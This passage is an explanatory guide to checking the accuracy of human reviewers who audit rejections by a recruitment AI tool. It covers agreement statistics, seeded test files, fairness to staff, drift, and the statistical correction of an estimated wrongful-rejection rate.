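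Two recent projects that built test data for recruitment AI found high agreement among people with shared guidelines. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), two experts independently judged whether 125 CVs suited particular jobs and had a kappa of 0.86. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), three people scored 80 pairs of job briefs and candidate profiles, and their average weighted kappa was 0.74. The lowest figures all involved the same person, which suggests that this person read the guidelines differently. These reviewers were preparing data rather than filling vacancies, so busy recruiters may agree less.

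Interviewers agree more when they hear the same answers. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Howes and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 reliability figures covering 32,428 people. Average reliability was 0.74 for interviewers on the same panel and 0.44 for those who met the candidate separately. Separate interviewers may ask different questions or meet the candidate on a better or worse day. Two reviewers who read the same file have the same evidence, as a panel does, but they can't influence each other as panel members can.

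Reviewers agree especially poorly when they rate broad impressions. In *Assessing Residency Applicants' Communication and Professionalism*, medical faculty gave 423 ratings to 125 applicants, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26. In *How Well Does the Standardized Video Interview Score Correlate with Traditional Interview*, 34 applicants had interviews at two or three hospitals, and the intraclass correlation was 0.02, which means almost no agreement.

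Reviewers agree more easily on narrow questions. In *Better Together* (2025), an outside coder read 60 transcripts of AI-scored interviews without seeing the AI's ratings, and recorded whether each candidate had demonstrated each of three programming skills. The coder and the AI agreed on 93% to 100% of candidates, depending on the skill. For JavaScript, kappa was 0.87, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.99. This compares a person with an AI rather than two people, but it supports using specific criteria.

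### Seeded cases

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. For example, both might subtract a two-year career gap from an applicant's payroll experience and wrongly reject the applicant. Lerner and Bergman found that recruiters mostly said they rejected candidates for missing skills, but the best predictor of rejection was that the candidate had never worked for a top technology company. The recruiters seem to share a habit of rejecting candidates without that background. Training everyone to follow it would increase agreement without making recruiters any better at finding applicants with the required skills.

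To measure accuracy, the employer needs seeded cases, which are files with a known correct verdict placed among ordinary ones. It can build a seeded wrongful rejection as follows:

1. Take an old application that meets every criterion according to the reference rating.
2. Change the name, employers and dates so that nobody recognises the applicant, and check that the details still fit together.
3. Add a realistic tool output, such as a low score caused by a missing column of text, which the reviewer will see only after the blind verdict.
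4. Ask a colleague to pick out the seeded files from a mixed set. If the colleague does much better than chance, rebuild them.
5. Mark the file in a hidden record so that software leaves it out of the hiring process and the error estimate.

Some seeded files should be correct rejections that look tempting to overturn, such as an applicant with famous employers but only eight months of payroll work. Otherwise, a reviewer who advanced everyone would score perfectly. The seeded set should also include borderline files, because reviewers will catch a higher share of obvious errors than of those that occur in real applications.

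The number of files an employer needs depends on what it wants to learn. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 seeded wrongful rejections, the 95% interval for their catch rate is 58% to 92%. The interval narrows to 65% to 90% with 32 of 40, and to 71% to 87% with 80 of 100. Forty files take about eight hours to read and are enough for a rough estimate of the whole team's catch rate. To estimate each reviewer's rate, the employer will have to combine results from several campaigns.

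Airports have used this method for years. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. The system gives officers feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Officers also see threats more often, which should reduce the number they miss, though the study did not test this.

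The main weakness is that officers can recognise some of the fakes. In one study, 51 officers rated 600 test images, and 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag. An officer who learns to spot the flaws could get a high score without becoming better at finding weapons. In recruitment, editing a complete, real application is therefore probably safer than inventing one.

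### Fairness to staff

Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded files, who will see their results and what happens if they do poorly. They don't need to know which files are seeded until they finish the batch. Weekly feedback that gives the reasons for each correct verdict offers them a chance to improve and to dispute a reference rating.

Small samples are a poor basis for judging a reviewer. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will catch 13 or fewer of 20 seeded errors about 9% of the time, so in a team of 12 such reviewers, at least one will probably score that low by chance. The employer should also compare reviewers only on randomly assigned files, since someone who gets the hardest vacancy will make more mistakes.

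EU rules for airports offer a reasonable model. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum catch rate retrain and must pass a test before they return to screening. An employer could likewise respond to low scores with retraining rather than discipline. If managers punish low scores, reviewers will have a reason to advance every doubtful file.

### Differences in strictness and changes over time

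An employer can use McNemar's test to check whether one reviewer is stricter than another. The test compares how many errors each reviewer found that the other did not. In the table of 200 files, each found 10 such errors, so neither is stricter. If Reviewer A had found 16 and Reviewer B four, the split would be uneven enough to occur only about 1% of the time between equally strict reviewers. Kappa would barely change, rising from 0.44 to 0.45.

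When reviewers disagree, the stricter one may be right. In the study described earlier, senior doctors scored applications for a medical training post higher than trainees did, but the scores alone could not show which group was right. Seeded cases or reference ratings can show which reviewers are more accurate.

Drift is a gradual change in how a reviewer applies the standard. Tracking the share of applicants each reviewer judges suitable can help detect it. If 18% of applicants in the mixed queue are suitable and a reviewer reads 200 files a month, the share they judge suitable will usually fall between 13% and 23%. A drop to 10% deserves a closer look, though a change in the applicants may explain it. Comparing the reviewer's share with that of a colleague who reads random files from the same queue helps to rule this out.

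The employer can also show a reviewer the same file again after several weeks to test whether they agree with their own earlier rating. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used five repeated questions in this way. When Kickresume's recruiters unknowingly saw a CV twice, they were consistent about unsuitable candidates, but only 40% of those they judged suitable got a "yes" both times. Kickresume gives few details of this test, so the figure is only a warning that reviewers may be inconsistent. An employer with a single reviewer can still use repeats.

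If all reviewers become stricter together, their agreement will stay the same. The employer therefore needs new seeded cases of similar difficulty each month. It should hold a recalibration session, in which reviewers discuss disputed files and practise on new ones, when any of the following happens:

- reviewers catch fewer than 80% of the last 40 seeded wrongful rejections
- disagreements between two reviewers go mostly one way
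- three disputes concern the same criterion
- the job criteria or the review form change

The numbers in this list are judgements, and an employer should adjust them to its own results.

### Settling disputes and checking reviews

When two reviewers disagree, a third should read the file blind before seeing their verdicts and reasons, then decide and write down why. If 20 of the 100 double-read files need a third review, the extra work takes about four hours. The employer must calculate agreement from the original verdicts, because reviewers will nearly always appear to agree after their disputes are settled.

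*EHR-Bench* used a similar procedure for its main data. One expert reviewed every record, another took the difficult cases, and a third settled disagreements using the original documents and criteria. The experts distinguished an applicant who failed a requirement from one whose CV didn't mention it, and left unresolved cases pending. In a final audit, 395 of 400 records were correct, but the researchers did not test how much the third expert contributed.

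Managers should also have a random sample of completed reviews rechecked, including those that found no error. Each week, the quality lead could reread 20 files, check that the quoted evidence is in the application, and look at any verdict that changed after the reviewer saw the tool's output. Twenty files are too few to prove much about accuracy, but the quality lead can use them to spot reasons that explain nothing, skipped criteria and reviewers who copy the same sentence into every form. Someone else should occasionally reread the quality lead's reviews.

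### Correcting the 3% estimate

The estimate of 3% from 12 wrongful rejections in 400 random files assumed that reviewers made no mistakes. To correct it, the employer needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of wrongful rejections that reviewers catch, and specificity is the share of correct rejections that they leave alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which concerns AI judges rather than people, sets out the relationship:

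observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 2.5%. That is about 228 of the 9,000 rejected applicants instead of 270. The 400 files would contain about ten wrongful rejections, and reviewers would have caught about eight of them and wrongly flagged about four other files. If the employer treats the sensitivity and specificity as exact, the 95% interval becomes 0.9% to 5.3%.

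The result depends heavily on the specificity, because almost all the files are correct rejections:

| Specificity | Corrected rate with 80% sensitivity | Equivalent among 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8% | 338 |
| 99% | 2.5% | 228 |
| 98% | 1.3% | 115 |
| 97% | 0% | 0 |

Below 97%, the formula gives a negative number, a problem that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes for medical tests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports zero in such cases. This avoids an impossible answer, but the zero isn't evidence that an employer's tool made no mistakes. The correction is also unstable when reviewers distinguish the two kinds of file poorly, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 80%, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected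 rate by ten points.

Seeded cases can't measure specificity precisely enough. If reviewers raise one false alarm in 100 seeded correct rejections, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%. With 80% sensitivity, that uncertainty alone means the corrected error rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles such uncertainty by recalculating the result 10,000 times with slightly different data and rates. The resulting interval reflects the uncertainty but is still wide.

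Checking every reported error works better. If further review confirms eight of the 12, the employer no longer needs the specificity and can divide the confirmed rate of 2% by the sensitivity of 80% to get 2.5%, or 225 people. The interval is 1.3% to 4.9% if the sensitivity is exactly 80%. But 40 seeded cases are too few to rule out a sensitivity of 65% or 90%, which would change the estimate to 277 or 200 people. This method assumes that the people who confirm the errors are right, so they should read the files blind.

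Reviewers' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch, must describe the same kind of verdict as the error rate it is used to correct; *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns against combining rates that count different things. For example, an employer that measures how often reviewers notice a misread criterion can't use that figure to correct the number of wrongly rejected people, because one applicant may have several misread criteria. If flagged files are easier to judge than unflagged ones, the employer must also correct each group separately before combining them.

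These mistakes also affect the rule of accepting up to seven errors in 400 files. At the reviewer rates above, false alarms would make an acceptable batch, with 1% wrongful rejections, fail about 42% of the time instead of 5%. The employer should therefore count only confirmed errors. But because reviewers miss a fifth of the real errors, a batch with 3% wrongful rejections would then pass about 25% of the time instead of 9%. Lowering the limit to five confirmed errors would reduce that to about 8%, while an acceptable batch would fail about 10% of the time.
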